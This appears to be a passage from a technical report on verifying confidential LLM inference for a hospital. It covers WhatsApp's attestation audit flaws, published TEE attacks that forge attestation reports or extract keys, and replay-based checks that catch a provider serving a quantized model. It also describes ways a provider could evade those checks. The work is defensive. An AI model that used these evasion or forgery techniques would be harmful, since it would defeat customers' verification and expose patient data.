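An AMD chip's firmware version appears both in the attestation report and in AMD's certificate for the key that signs the report. An attacker who has taken over old firmware can put any version number in the report, but can't sign with the key for a newer version. WhatsApp's client read only the number in the report, so a chip running old, compromised firmware could have passed as fully patched. The client now compares four version numbers in the report with those in AMD's certificate. NCC Group found the same flaw in a separate review.

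The report also contained no nonce, so although it covered the server's public key, the server could reuse one report for any number of connections. Hess and colleagues describe how insiders could have exploited this. The insiders would buy an AMD server, boot the genuine WhatsApp image on it, and extract the server's private key once, unobserved in a laboratory. They would then put an ordinary computer with that key and report in the path of the phones' traffic, where it could decrypt the requests.

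Meta's attestation report now includes the random number that the phone sends at the start of each TLS connection, and the phone checks that it is there. This stops replay attacks but not relay attacks, because the number is one of the values that Sardar's group later showed to be insufficient. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, a blog post from April 2026, recommends attesting a value derived from the handshake itself.

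The client also accepted a report from any genuine AMD chip, whoever owned it. Keys extracted from compromised chips are freely available online, and AMD still issues certificates for those chips. An insider could have signed false reports with one of these keys without breaking any hardware. The consultants recommended three measures:

- Meta should certify each of its processors and publish the certificates in a log.
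- The client should check the chip's identifier in AMD's certificate as well as the one in the report, since anyone with a stolen key can write whatever they like in the report.
- Meta should avoid the kind of signing key that AMD issues to a whole cloud company, because a single compromised chip could leak it, and the log would never list that chip.

Meta adopted part of this. It records each server's identifier when the server first joins, to detect later changes. It also publishes digests of the chips' certificates in Cloudflare's log. Outsiders can see which chips Meta lists, but not whether anyone tampered with them before the servers joined. The consultants therefore rated the issue as partly resolved.

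#### Images that nobody outside could rebuild

Meta's engineers compiled the machine's boot firmware by hand and put it in an internal file store, from which the deployment process fetched it. Hess and colleagues describe how a developer could replace this firmware with a version that compares only the first four bytes of the kernel files' hashes instead of all 32. The altered version would pass every ordinary test. The developer could then search for a malicious initial RAM disk whose hash starts with the same four bytes, which would take about 4.3 billion attempts, a feasible number for a computer. The altered firmware's measurement would appear in the public log, but nobody could tell that it was wrong, because nobody can rebuild the firmware from source and compare.

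This issue is also partly resolved. Meta now builds these programs from version-controlled source or checks them against a list of digests, and it moved the model server to the open-source engine vLLM. But outsiders still couldn't reproduce the images at the time of the fix review.

#### Checks that were missing or had no effect

The other two high-severity issues were simpler, and Meta fixed both. Cloudflare keeps several logs for Meta, and the client didn't check which one a record came from, so an insider could have published a malicious image in a test log that nobody watched. The model machines also switched their GPUs to confidential mode without requesting attestation reports from them, so a device that imitated a GPU could have recorded the data and passed it on to a real one.

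A check can also detect a problem without stopping the system. One program in the virtual machine compared the model files and prompts with their log records. When the consultants altered a file, the program printed an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway. The configuration made the operating system run the check first but did not make the service depend on the result. Meta added the dependency, and a new test showed that the service no longer starts when the check fails.

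Meta left one gap in the same area open. It computes the digest of a folder of private files by hashing each file and then hashing the results in order of file name, but it leaves out the names themselves. If a folder contains one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones, an insider could rename the first to something the software ignores and give its old name to the second. As long as the alphabetical order stays the same, the digest doesn't change, and the model gets the wrong prompt. Meta replied that these files can't contain code and that its internal reviews make the attack harder.

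### How much Meta fixed, and what the second review adds

Trail of Bits checked Meta's fixes in April and May 2025, and confirmed one more in August.

| Outcome | All issues | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 16 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Partly resolved | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Left | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Two of the eight issues that Meta left unresolved might let a host learn about messages without breaking encryption. The length of an encrypted answer reveals roughly how long the summary is, and the tokenizer's pattern of memory access may reveal which words it is processing. The consultants didn't attempt the second attack. Neither leak would show up in an attestation report, so a verifier that performs all nine steps would miss both.

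NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review in the first half of 2025 and reported 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, left one open because of planned development, and accepted the risk of the other four. Bakos Lang and colleagues rated the three most notable findings medium or lower. Two of these overlapped with Trail of Bits' findings. The new one was that the hypervisor could attach extra network cards to the virtual machine, which could have let data leak out.

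One of the overlapping findings was that the client put no age limit on log records, so an old image with a known vulnerability would have passed indefinitely. NCC Group rated this medium, while Trail of Bits rated it informational, its lowest grade. Severity counts therefore depend partly on the auditor, so a hospital that receives a provider's audit should read the findings as well as the totals.

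NCC Group also questioned the log itself. Meta's documents used the term "inclusion proofs", which normally means proofs that an entry belongs to a hash tree, but Cloudflare was only signing digests and publishing them on a server. Trail of Bits had pointed out that, as a result, nothing tied each batch of entries to the one before. Cloudflare could have shown two researchers different entries in the same place at different times. This could help Meta deceive users only if the two companies colluded. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so the users' main protection is the damage Cloudflare's reputation would suffer if it were caught.

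### What WhatsApp's app checks now

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, describes the current checks. The app contains five trust anchors, values that Meta builds into it so that no server has to supply them:

- AMD's root key;
- revocation lists for AMD's intermediate certificates;
- the lowest acceptable firmware versions;
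- the permitted processor and machine settings;
- Cloudflare's public key.

When a phone connects, software in the virtual machine creates a new key pair and requests a new attestation report. The app checks that the report covers that key and the phone's random number, that the signature leads to AMD's root key, and that the firmware and settings are acceptable. It also requires a valid log record for the machine image and for the other files that the policy lists, such as the application's container. Each kind of file has its own log, and the app accepts a record only from the log for that kind of file. If any check fails, the phone sends no messages.

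The minimum versions are hard-coded in the app, so they change only when the user updates it. Meta partly compensates for this inside the service. The orchestrator, the first machine a request reaches, checks the model machines on the user's behalf. For each minimum version, it applies the higher of the phone's value and its own.

Log records now expire after weeks for the base machine image and after months for a model. To withdraw a release sooner, Meta adds it to a revocation list, which it publishes every three hours with signatures that last 24 hours. The server sends the list to the phone, so a dishonest host could withhold the latest version, but only until the old signature expires. Revocation protects against a rogue employee or an intruder, but less so against Meta itself, which maintains the list. If Meta didn't want to revoke a release, the release would stay acceptable until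 its record expired, and Meta could ask Cloudflare for a new record.

Checking expiry dates also requires an accurate clock, and a malicious host could give a virtual machine the wrong time. The machines therefore get the time from an authenticated network source when they boot, then track it with a processor counter that the hypervisor can't change.

GPU checks have become stricter too. Each virtual machine compares its GPU's report with NVIDIA's reference values, accepts only the firmware versions Meta uses, and shuts down if anything doesn't match. This addresses the weakness of accepting any version NVIDIA has ever released.

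The log is still a simple one kept by a third party, not a hash tree. Meta now states this in a footnote, although the paper's list of threats still uses the term "inclusion proof". The log contains digests of the models and system prompts, but Meta keeps the models and prompts themselves private.

Users can also record their sessions and export them from the app as transparency reports. A report contains what the user sent and received, the attestation report and certificates of each TEE that handled the request, and Cloudflare's timestamped signatures. Meta leaves this feature off by default.

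### Who does the checking

The best part of the design is that the phone runs its checks automatically on every connection. But Meta writes the app and doesn't publish its source code. Anyone can examine the compiled app, though Bakos Lang and colleagues expect this to take significant work. The app can establish only that Meta has logged the software, so someone else has to get the software and look for a backdoor.

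Few users could do that. Someone who turned on transparency reports would still need to find each digest in the log, obtain the matching image and analyse it. Specialists are more likely to do this, and Meta offers rewards for reported flaws. It releases the images to researchers it considers eligible, but may hold one back while a security fix it contains is still confidential, typically for up to 90 days. Since records for the base image expire after weeks, an image could go in and out of service before any outside researcher saw it. Trail of Bits had recommended a fixed maximum delay, with an independent reviewer to examine any image that Meta couldn't release in time. It also asked for public tools that collect and verify log entries automatically.

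Paid reviewers get better access, including the source code, but they review only one version. At one release a week, Meta would have produced more than 70 new base images between Trail of Bits' last full fix review in May 2025 and the October 2026 white paper. Most of those changes are probably routine updates, but a reviewer would have to look at them to know.

Unlike a WhatsApp user, the hospital can write its own verifier or choose who does, and its contract can require access to the source code and notice of each release. But it is easier to single out. WhatsApp sends requests through an outside relay that hides who is asking, so Meta would find it hard to direct one person to a compromised machine. The hospital's provider knows which customer is calling and could treat it differently from the others. The hospital therefore can't assume that other customers' checks protect it, and it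 needs a named person who approves releases and responds when the verifier refuses one.

The hospital should also test the verifier with bad evidence before relying on it. Trail of Bits says such negative tests could have caught many of the issues in WhatsApp's system. The hospital's engineers could try an old report with its old nonce, a report with debugging on, a firmware version that doesn't match the certificate, an expired log record, and the digest of an 8-bit copy of the model. The client should refuse to send notes in every case, and the engineers should repeat the tests whenever the verifier changes.

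## When the hardware evidence itself is forged

The verifier's checks all assume that only a genuine processor running the vendor's own firmware can sign a report with these contents. Since autumn 2025, researchers have found ways to break this assumption on both Intel and AMD servers. One requires $159 of parts and brief physical access to the machine, and several require no physical access.

### Why one key is enough

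A provider that extracts the signing key from a single processor can forge a report on any ordinary computer. The report can show the measurement the hospital expects, debugging switched off, and the hospital's nonce next to a public key of the provider's choice. Its signature chains to the chip vendor's root certificate because the vendor certified the extracted key. The provider can then run an 8-bit copy of the model on an unprotected server, read the patient notes and sign a receipt for every summary.

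If the report is forged, the hospital also loses its assurance about the GPU. It had reasoned that a machine with the right measurement must have checked its GPU at boot, but the machine described in the forged report never existed.

If the verifier accepts any genuine chip, as WhatsApp's app did when consultants reviewed it, the stolen key can come from a second-hand server instead of the one that answers the hospital. A provider that stole the key from its own machine has no reason to report the theft, so the vendor may never learn of it.

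An attacker can also make the genuine processor sign a false measurement without extracting its key. This works only on a machine the attacker controls, and a patch may stop it, but the hospital's verifier still receives a validly signed report.

### Attacks through the memory

A processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before sending it to the memory modules. On current servers, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, and the processor can't tell whether the data it reads back is the latest version. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls this a step back from Intel's older desktop chips, which had stronger protection but could encrypt only 512 MB, compared with up to 1 TB on server chips. Someone who can open the server can place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot.

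In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack on Intel SGX on servers with the older DDR4 memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, according to SecurityWeek. The researchers extracted attestation keys, which they said let an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

Later that month, many of the same researchers announced TEE.fail, which works on DDR5, the memory in servers that support Intel TDX. Chuang and colleagues built the equipment for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated lab instruments, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted the signing key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", meaning it had every security update, and could then sign TDX reports for software running without TDX.

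They also took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer and presented it as their own. Using the two together, they ran a front end for a language model and a programming tool with no TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. A provider could cheat the hospital in much the same way.

The AMD result was narrower. On a Zen 5 processor, the team extracted a signing key belonging to a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key, so it didn't forge an AMD report. The attack is still a risk for the hospital, because the private keys for its encrypted connection and its receipts are stored in the same kind of memory.

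*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer with $159 of parts, not counting development and assembly. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, which made it easier to notice. This interposer runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, and the rest of the attack is done in software. On Intel TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine and gave it the measurement of a legitimate one. Intel's firmware then produced a valid report containing the false measurement.

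Intel's stronger memory setting, cryptographic integrity, stops DDRop from tampering with someone else's virtual machine. It doesn't stop attackers from forging the measurement of a virtual machine they launched themselves, so the hospital's provider, which launches its own, could still forge one. The effect on AMD SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

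### Attacks through software

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that needs no physical access. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware, as a provider with its own servers does. AMD tells customers to trust neither, so SEV-SNP is supposed to stop this attack. The researchers, at ETH Zurich, interfered with how the chip sets up SEV-SNP at start-up, without extracting any keys. In every attempt, a genuine AMD processor then signed the measurement of a harmless image while a malicious one was running.

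In another test, the researchers switched on debugging in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation, which let the host read and write its memory. The change took an average of 1.59 milliseconds over 1,006 runs, and the virtual machine could not detect it. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) records the flaw as CVE-2025-54510.

Three more attacks reached similar results through different flaws, so the patch for one doesn't close the next:

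- Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, forged attestation on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors in 1 to 25 milliseconds.
- Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *Staleus*, needed only the hypervisor on the same two generations, and could forge the record in which the chip keeps a virtual machine's measurement and debug setting.
- Mior, which became public in November 2026, needs the hypervisor, the motherboard's firmware and a plug-in device such as a graphics card. A company that hosts language models has plenty of those.

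The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the Mior team gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one on a Zen 5 chip. Skyfall, a second attack from the same week, can read secrets without forging anything. The Skyfall team recovered a disk encryption key from a test machine, though they had altered its kernel to make the key easier to catch.

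All four forgeries are on AMD, but that doesn't show that Intel is safer. Schlüter and colleagues first considered Intel, but its corresponding checks are proprietary and undocumented, so they turned to AMD, which publishes much more. Google's security researchers had earlier examined how Intel's TDX handles malicious motherboard firmware. They found no weakness but complained about the missing specification and source code.

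### When a stolen secret defeats the patch

A patch normally helps the verifier as well as the machine, because AMD's signing key changes with the firmware version. For each layer of firmware, the chip starts from a root secret and hashes it repeatedly:

*s*(*v*) = *H* applied 255 − *v* times to the root secret

Here *v* is the firmware's security version, and the chip derives the signing key from *s*(*v*). Firmware at version 20 can hash *s*(20) to get *s*(19), but it can't reverse the hash to get *s*(21). An attacker who breaks old firmware can therefore sign only as that version or an older one, and a verifier that requires a newer version rejects the report.

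Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the root secret from an AMD EPYC 7003 processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Their attack, BadFuse, uses only software. An attacker with this secret can compute the signing key for any firmware version, so a machine running firmware from 2021 can produce a report that makes it appear fully patched.

The first step exploits a flaw in old firmware to run the attacker's own code on the chip's security processor. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls that step a "legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the complete chain, AMD replied that its expert saw no need for action because the chain depends on a flaw already disclosed. That reply is hard to accept for SEV-SNP, because whoever controls the server can put the old firmware back. A verifier was supposed to see the old version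 in the report, but the stolen secret removes that protection.

The hospital can simply refuse every report from the 7003 series. AMD has a separate intermediate certificate for each processor family, so a key from a 7003 chip can't pass as a key from a newer family.

| Attack | Hardware shown | Access needed | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Physical; under $1,000 | Stolen attestation key | Out of scope |
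| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, DDR5 | Physical; under $1,000 | Stolen key from a fully updated machine | Out of scope |
| DDRop | Intel TDX, DDR5 | Brief physical access, then software; $159 in parts | False measurement | Out of scope |
| BadFuse | AMD EPYC 7003 | Software | Keys for every firmware version | No action |
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | False measurement | Patch |
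| BreakFAST | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Hypervisor | False measurement | Patch |
| Staleus | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Hypervisor | Forged record of the machine | Accepted as in scope; advisory |
| Mior | AMD Zen 5 | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware, plug-in device | False measurement | Patch, still reaching servers in December 2026 |

### Where the vendors draw the line

The last column follows a rule that both companies published years ago. They treat attacks by the host's software as product flaws and fix them, but they consider attacks by someone who has opened the server to be outside the product's guarantees.

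Intel responded to WireTap and a related DDR4 attack, Battering RAM, by citing its own 2021 paper. Intel said that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against tampering or replay, and that it would not issue a CVE, the usual identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged. On the same day, AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, since physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop.

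AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a physical attack that could run an attacker's code on the security processor. AMD placed this attack outside its threat model too, but it released firmware updates anyway and identified a bit in the platform information that shows whether a machine has them.

No similar fix is possible for the memory attacks, at least on existing chips. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the encryption engine. *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a hardware fix. It notes that Intel discontinued the desktop version of SGX partly because of its performance, although that version resisted this kind of attack.

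According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel also plans to drop SGX after its next generation of server chips and promises better attestation for TDX, without giving dates. TDX reports now pass through small SGX programs on their way to the verifier, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes, and the TEE.fail attack took its key from one of them. A new design might close that route, but it wouldn't by itself strengthen the memory encryption.

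### Why the operator matters most

The vendors' rule makes sense for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers or other tenants. It suits the hospital poorly, because the hospital wants attestation out of doubt about the provider. If the provider owns the servers, the rule leaves their physical security to the provider. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch among blockchain services, many of which use TEEs to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine.

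The operator also has more time than an intruder, who has to get into the data centre, install something and leave without being seen. The operator can work on a spare server for months, and once it has a key, it needs no altered hardware in the racks an auditor might inspect.

The way security flaws are disclosed also favours the operator. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud companies, who may be the attackers, must learn of a flaw before their customers do, because they install the patches. The team reported Fabricked to AMD on 3 August 2025. AMD released the first fixed firmware in late November and published its bulletin on 14 April 2026. For more than four months, server operators could install the fix while customers had no public reason to demand it.

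Attestation is still useful against a dishonest provider. Without it, the provider can lower the model's precision by editing one setting and later call it a mistake. With attestation, the provider has to break a processor's protection and forge documents to pass the hospital's checks with a cheaper model, and some of its staff will know. Probably few companies would take that risk to save on GPUs. But the provider is now deterred more by fear of being caught than by the cost of the equipment.

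### Defences and what they leave open

**Firmware minimums** protect against flaws that a patch can fix, provided the signing key is still secret. For Fabricked, AMD's bulletin lists the lowest safe SEV-SNP firmware version as 0x1C on the EPYC 8004 and 9004 series and 0x5 on the 9005 series. The hospital can itself check the versions in both the certificate and the report against these minimums.

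Each new attack makes these minimum firmware versions obsolete. AMD's SEV firmware for Mior is dated 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December, so the hospital should ask the provider when its own servers will have both. An auditor who opens a stored report in 2028 should compare its firmware version with every bulletin published since the report was made, because the report may come from firmware that could sign a false measurement. Requiring a minimum version does not protect against TEE.fail, which extracted its key from a fully updated machine.

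**Lists of accepted processors** stop a provider from using a key it stole somewhere else. Each chip has an identifier in its vendor's certificate or in the report, and the verifier accepts only identifiers on the list, as WhatsApp tries to do for its own servers. The protection depends on who writes the list, because a provider that writes its own can include a chip it has broken.

Several schemes therefore ask another organisation to vouch for the machines:

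- In *TEE Anchor*, the organisation that manages the servers signs a certificate for each chip's identifier. Checking it added about 5 milliseconds on Intel TDX, and the method covers AMD and Arm too.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are built in much the same way, but only for SGX and TDX.
- *Proof of Cloud* ties a report to a data centre through a TPM. A signature from a physical TPM takes about 550 milliseconds, and the TPM brings weaknesses of its own.
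- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Members may have to witness a machine in person, and adding one takes a majority vote.

AMD's company-wide signing keys for cloud providers also show which provider runs a machine. *TEE Anchor* counts this as a defence, although WhatsApp's reviewers worried that such a key could leak. A list of individual chips avoids that risk.

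None of these schemes can detect an attack on a machine that is on the list. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes physical attacks inside the organisation and tampering before delivery. A key copied while the server was in transit would belong to a listed chip and pass every check.

**Control of the data centre** deals with physical access. Imamura argues that nobody with an incentive to cheat should have physical access to the machine, and suggests a cloud company as the neutral host because it guards its buildings and often keeps their locations secret. The hospital would require the provider to rent confidential machines from a company with no stake in the contract. This works only with a list of that company's chips. Without the list, the provider could serve the notes from its own building with a stolen key, and the report wouldn't show where it came from.

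The main worry is then the cloud company. It controls the hypervisor, so the hospital still needs to require minimum firmware versions. De Meulemeester and colleagues list others who might reach a guarded server: rogue technicians and contractors, anyone who handles the hardware before it arrives, and authorities who compel access by law. A hospital that fears a foreign government gains little from a neutral host in that government's jurisdiction.

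**Hardware from several vendors** strengthens some guarantees and weakens others. Suppose the hospital sends every request to an Intel machine and an AMD machine and accepts a result only if both support it. Suppose also that an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each, and that the two chances are independent. The attacker can pass off a false result only by breaking both:

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

But the patient notes are now on both machines, and breaking either one exposes them:

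1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

The numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is optimistic. The same provider may have physical access to both machines, TEE.fail extracted secrets from both vendors' hardware, and both machines' GPUs would probably come from NVIDIA. The method suits builds of public source code, the use Hugenroth and colleagues proposed, because there is nothing to keep secret and the two outputs should be identical. It's a poor choice for patient notes unless the hospital worries more about a wrong summary than a leak.

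### What a forged report leaves standing

Suppose the hospital discovers in 2027 that its provider has forged every report since the contract began. The digest of the weights still identifies the model they agreed on, because anyone can download the public files and hash them again. The hospital's rebuild of the inference server still shows that the published program came from the published source. Unlike an attested build, neither check depends on a key inside a processor.

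The provider's own signatures and its transparency log entries also survive as evidence of what it promised and by what date, and a court may find them useful. The hospital can still identify the exact program and model, but it no longer has evidence that the provider ever ran either, that the program started on protected hardware and loaded those weights, or that any of the summaries came from them.

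## Checking the answer by recomputing it

Even if the provider forged every attestation report, the hospital can download the files that match the weights digest, run the contracted model on the notes it sent, and compare the output with the summaries it received. If the summaries came from a cheaper model, the comparison should reveal it. The hospital can apply this test to summaries that are months old.

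The hospital can't simply look for identical text, though, because two honest runs of the same model often differ.

### Why honest runs differ

Processors round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to survive rounding next to 10²⁰.

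A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and the GPU divides those sums among its cores. When the same request gives different results, the usual cause is a change in batch size. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the GPU divides the sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment, which the hospital can't see. People often blame cores that finish in a random order, but Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that this isn't the main cause, since a GPU that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave bit-identical results.

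When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. *DiFR* cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers, even with the random choice of words switched off. A different GPU model, software version or number of GPUs also changes the order of the additions.

Engineers can write GPU programs that always add in the same order, but these run more slowly. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that Thinking Machines' version gave the same answer every time but took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. The inference engines vLLM and SGLang now have similar modes, which *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested on one GPU. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode gave identical numbers in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B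 and vLLM's usual attention code, it matched in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the engine split the prompt into pieces of a different size. The researchers' own engine matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it generates text more slowly than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

Qin and colleagues promise identical numbers only for a fixed configuration, which includes the weights, the number formats and everything in the hardware and software that affects the values. For an exact rerun, the hospital therefore needs the runtime digest as well as the weights digest, along with the model and number of GPUs used, the exact prompt, the sampling settings and the random seed. The machine image that its engineers rebuilt can serve as the reference software, but the hospital has to record the sampling settings and the seed itself.

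Some designs make a repeated run give exactly the same output, so a dispute can be settled by checking whether the two outputs match. *EigenAI* (2026) treats the output as a function of the model, hardware architecture, prompt, seed and decoding settings. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the engine generate at normal speed, then replays the tokens in fixed-size groups and rolls back if the replay differs. The hospital can benefit only if its provider adopts such a design.

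### Scoring each token

Token-DiFR tolerates small differences and measures how large they are. It relies on how an engine picks each token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. The engine then adds random noise to each logit, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, and takes the token with the highest total:

total = logit + temperature × noise

The noise comes from a seed. If the hospital knows the seed, it can regenerate exactly the same noise, and then only rounding should separate its result from an honest provider's. A check goes like this:

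1. The hospital sends its request with a seed and keeps the notes, the seed and the summary.
2. Later, it feeds the notes and the finished summary to its reference copy of the model, which returns the logits for every position in one pass.
3. For each position, it adds the noise and finds the token that the reference copy would have picked.
4. The score for that position is the total of the reference copy's token minus the total of the provider's token, up to a fixed maximum.
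5. The hospital averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold, which it sets beforehand from honest runs.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the totals for the next word are 5.5 for "steady", 5.3 for "stable" and 1.1 for "critical". The score is 0 if the provider's summary has "steady", 0.2 if it has "stable" and 4.4 if it has "critical". Rounding might explain a score of 0.2, but it could not explain 4.4. Because the reference copy reads the provider's own text, one different word doesn't disrupt the rest of the comparison.

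A quantized model usually picks the same token as the original. On Llama 3.1 8B, *DiFR* found that 99% of tokens from honest set-ups matched the reference exactly, as did 92% of tokens from a 4-bit copy. A single match is weak evidence that the original model ran, so the hospital has to pool many tokens.

The main result is that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of cheating batches a test catches against the share of honest batches it wrongly accuses, as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random batch of tokens from a cheating provider scores higher than a random batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

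The hospital has only one provider's batch in front of it and has to choose a threshold, and a false accusation could end a contract. The researchers therefore also report a stricter AUC, which counts only thresholds that accuse fewer than 1% of honest batches. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models:

| Output tokens pooled | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, stricter AUC | 8-bit cache, AUC | 8-bit cache, stricter AUC |
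|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The cache holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, and storing it in 8 bits is a subtler way to save memory than quantizing the weights. If a summary has 300 tokens, the hospital needs about 34 summaries to reach the last row, and it will have that many within a day or two.

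The reference software can matter more than the quantization. On this model, an honest bf16 copy running in Hugging Face's engine scored 0.06 on average against a vLLM reference, while the 4-bit copy in vLLM scored 0.05. A hospital that knew only the weights digest and picked the wrong engine for its reference could have accused an honest provider. The researchers left the Hugging Face runs out of their main baseline for this model. On the two smaller models, the choice of engine made almost no difference.

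The wrong template can mislead the hospital in the same way. Two of the public Llama 3.1 8B hosts that diverged from the researchers' reference used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference.

### What a replay costs, and how a provider might evade it

A GPU can read a finished text in parallel but has to write a new one token by token, so replaying an answer takes less GPU time than generating it. *DiFR* puts the difference at a factor of three to five per token, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts it at three to ten. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) claims that checking takes about 1% of the work of the original inference, but its formula counts only the prompt's tokens. The checker also has to process the answer, so the figure looks too low.

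The hospital would save less than one would expect from any of these numbers, because its notes are long and the provider also reads them in parallel. Suppose the notes have 4,000 tokens, the summary has 300, and writing a token takes five times as much computing as reading one. The provider then uses 4,000 + 5 × 300 = 5,500 units of computing, while the replay only reads tokens and uses 4,300, or 78% as much. Replaying one summary in fifty would still add only about 1.6% to the computing, plus the cost of renting a GPU and the time to load 140 GB of weights.

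The hospital picks the summaries to replay after it has received them, so the provider can't recognise a test and treat it better, as it could with separate test questions. The result applies to the batch rather than to any one summary. If the provider used a 4-bit copy for one request in twenty, the average score would rise by only about a twentieth as much as if it used the copy for every request, and the hospital would need far more tokens to notice.

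The provider has to accept the hospital's seed and use a published sampling method, as vLLM does. A provider that chose the seed could try several and deliver the answer it liked best. Without a shared seed, the hospital could measure how likely the provider's tokens are, on average, under the reference copy. This check needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens to detect changes such as quantization, and a provider can defeat it. When the researchers lowered the temperature of a 4-bit copy until its average came out right, the check did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

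At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so the hospital doesn't need a seed. But a provider that knows customers run their checks at temperature zero could use the genuine model for those requests alone. The hospital can prevent this by requesting all its summaries at temperature zero.

### Comparing the model's internal numbers

At each position, a model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, before it picks a token. Activations change under quantization even when the token stays the same, so they reveal more per token. Activation-DiFR has the provider record them. Sending them all would take too much data, so the provider and the hospital both multiply their activations by the same random matrix *P*, which reduces them to a handful of numbers, and the hospital measures the distance between the results:

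*d* = ‖*P a*(provider) − *P a*(hospital)‖

Random projections like this roughly preserve distances, so a large difference in the activations stays large.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997, or 0.985 on the stricter measure. Detecting the 8-bit cache took 16 tokens, so the hospital could judge each summary separately. The hospital doesn't need the seed for this check, but the provider has to modify its server and send extra data. When both sides used the same type of GPU, less than half a byte per token was enough to detect the 8-bit cache. With the provider on older A100 GPUs and the verifier on H200s, reaching an AUC of 0.999 took 7.25 bytes per token.

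But activations can match even if the genuine model didn't write the text. A provider could have a cheap model or a person write the summary, then run the genuine model over it and record the activations. Rinberg and colleagues say such methods prove "reconstructability rather than generation authenticity". *DiFR* makes the same objection to earlier fingerprinting methods, and the objection applies to Activation-DiFR too.

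*DiFR* replies that a provider has to run the correct model over the text to forge the activations, so it must do the computation it was trying to avoid. This is a good reply for the hospital's summaries. By the arithmetic above, running the genuine model over the finished text takes 78% of the compute of an honest run, so a forger could save at most 22%, and it still has to run the substitute model. The reply is weaker when answers are long. For a 500-token question and a 2,000-token answer, the pass takes only 24% of the compute of an honest run, which leaves up to three quarters to save. The reply also doesn't apply to a provider that wants to change what the summary says rather than save money.

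Token-DiFR catches both kinds of provider, because the tokens must be the ones the genuine model would pick under the hospital's seed. If a cheap model's tokens all pass, the provider has done nothing wrong, as Song notes of a similar case. For example, in speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference, a small model drafts text and the large one approves each token. The researchers recommend using the two checks together for critical applications. They haven't tested either on a server that uses speculative decoding, though they describe how Token-DiFR could handle one.

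### Proving a sample of the computation

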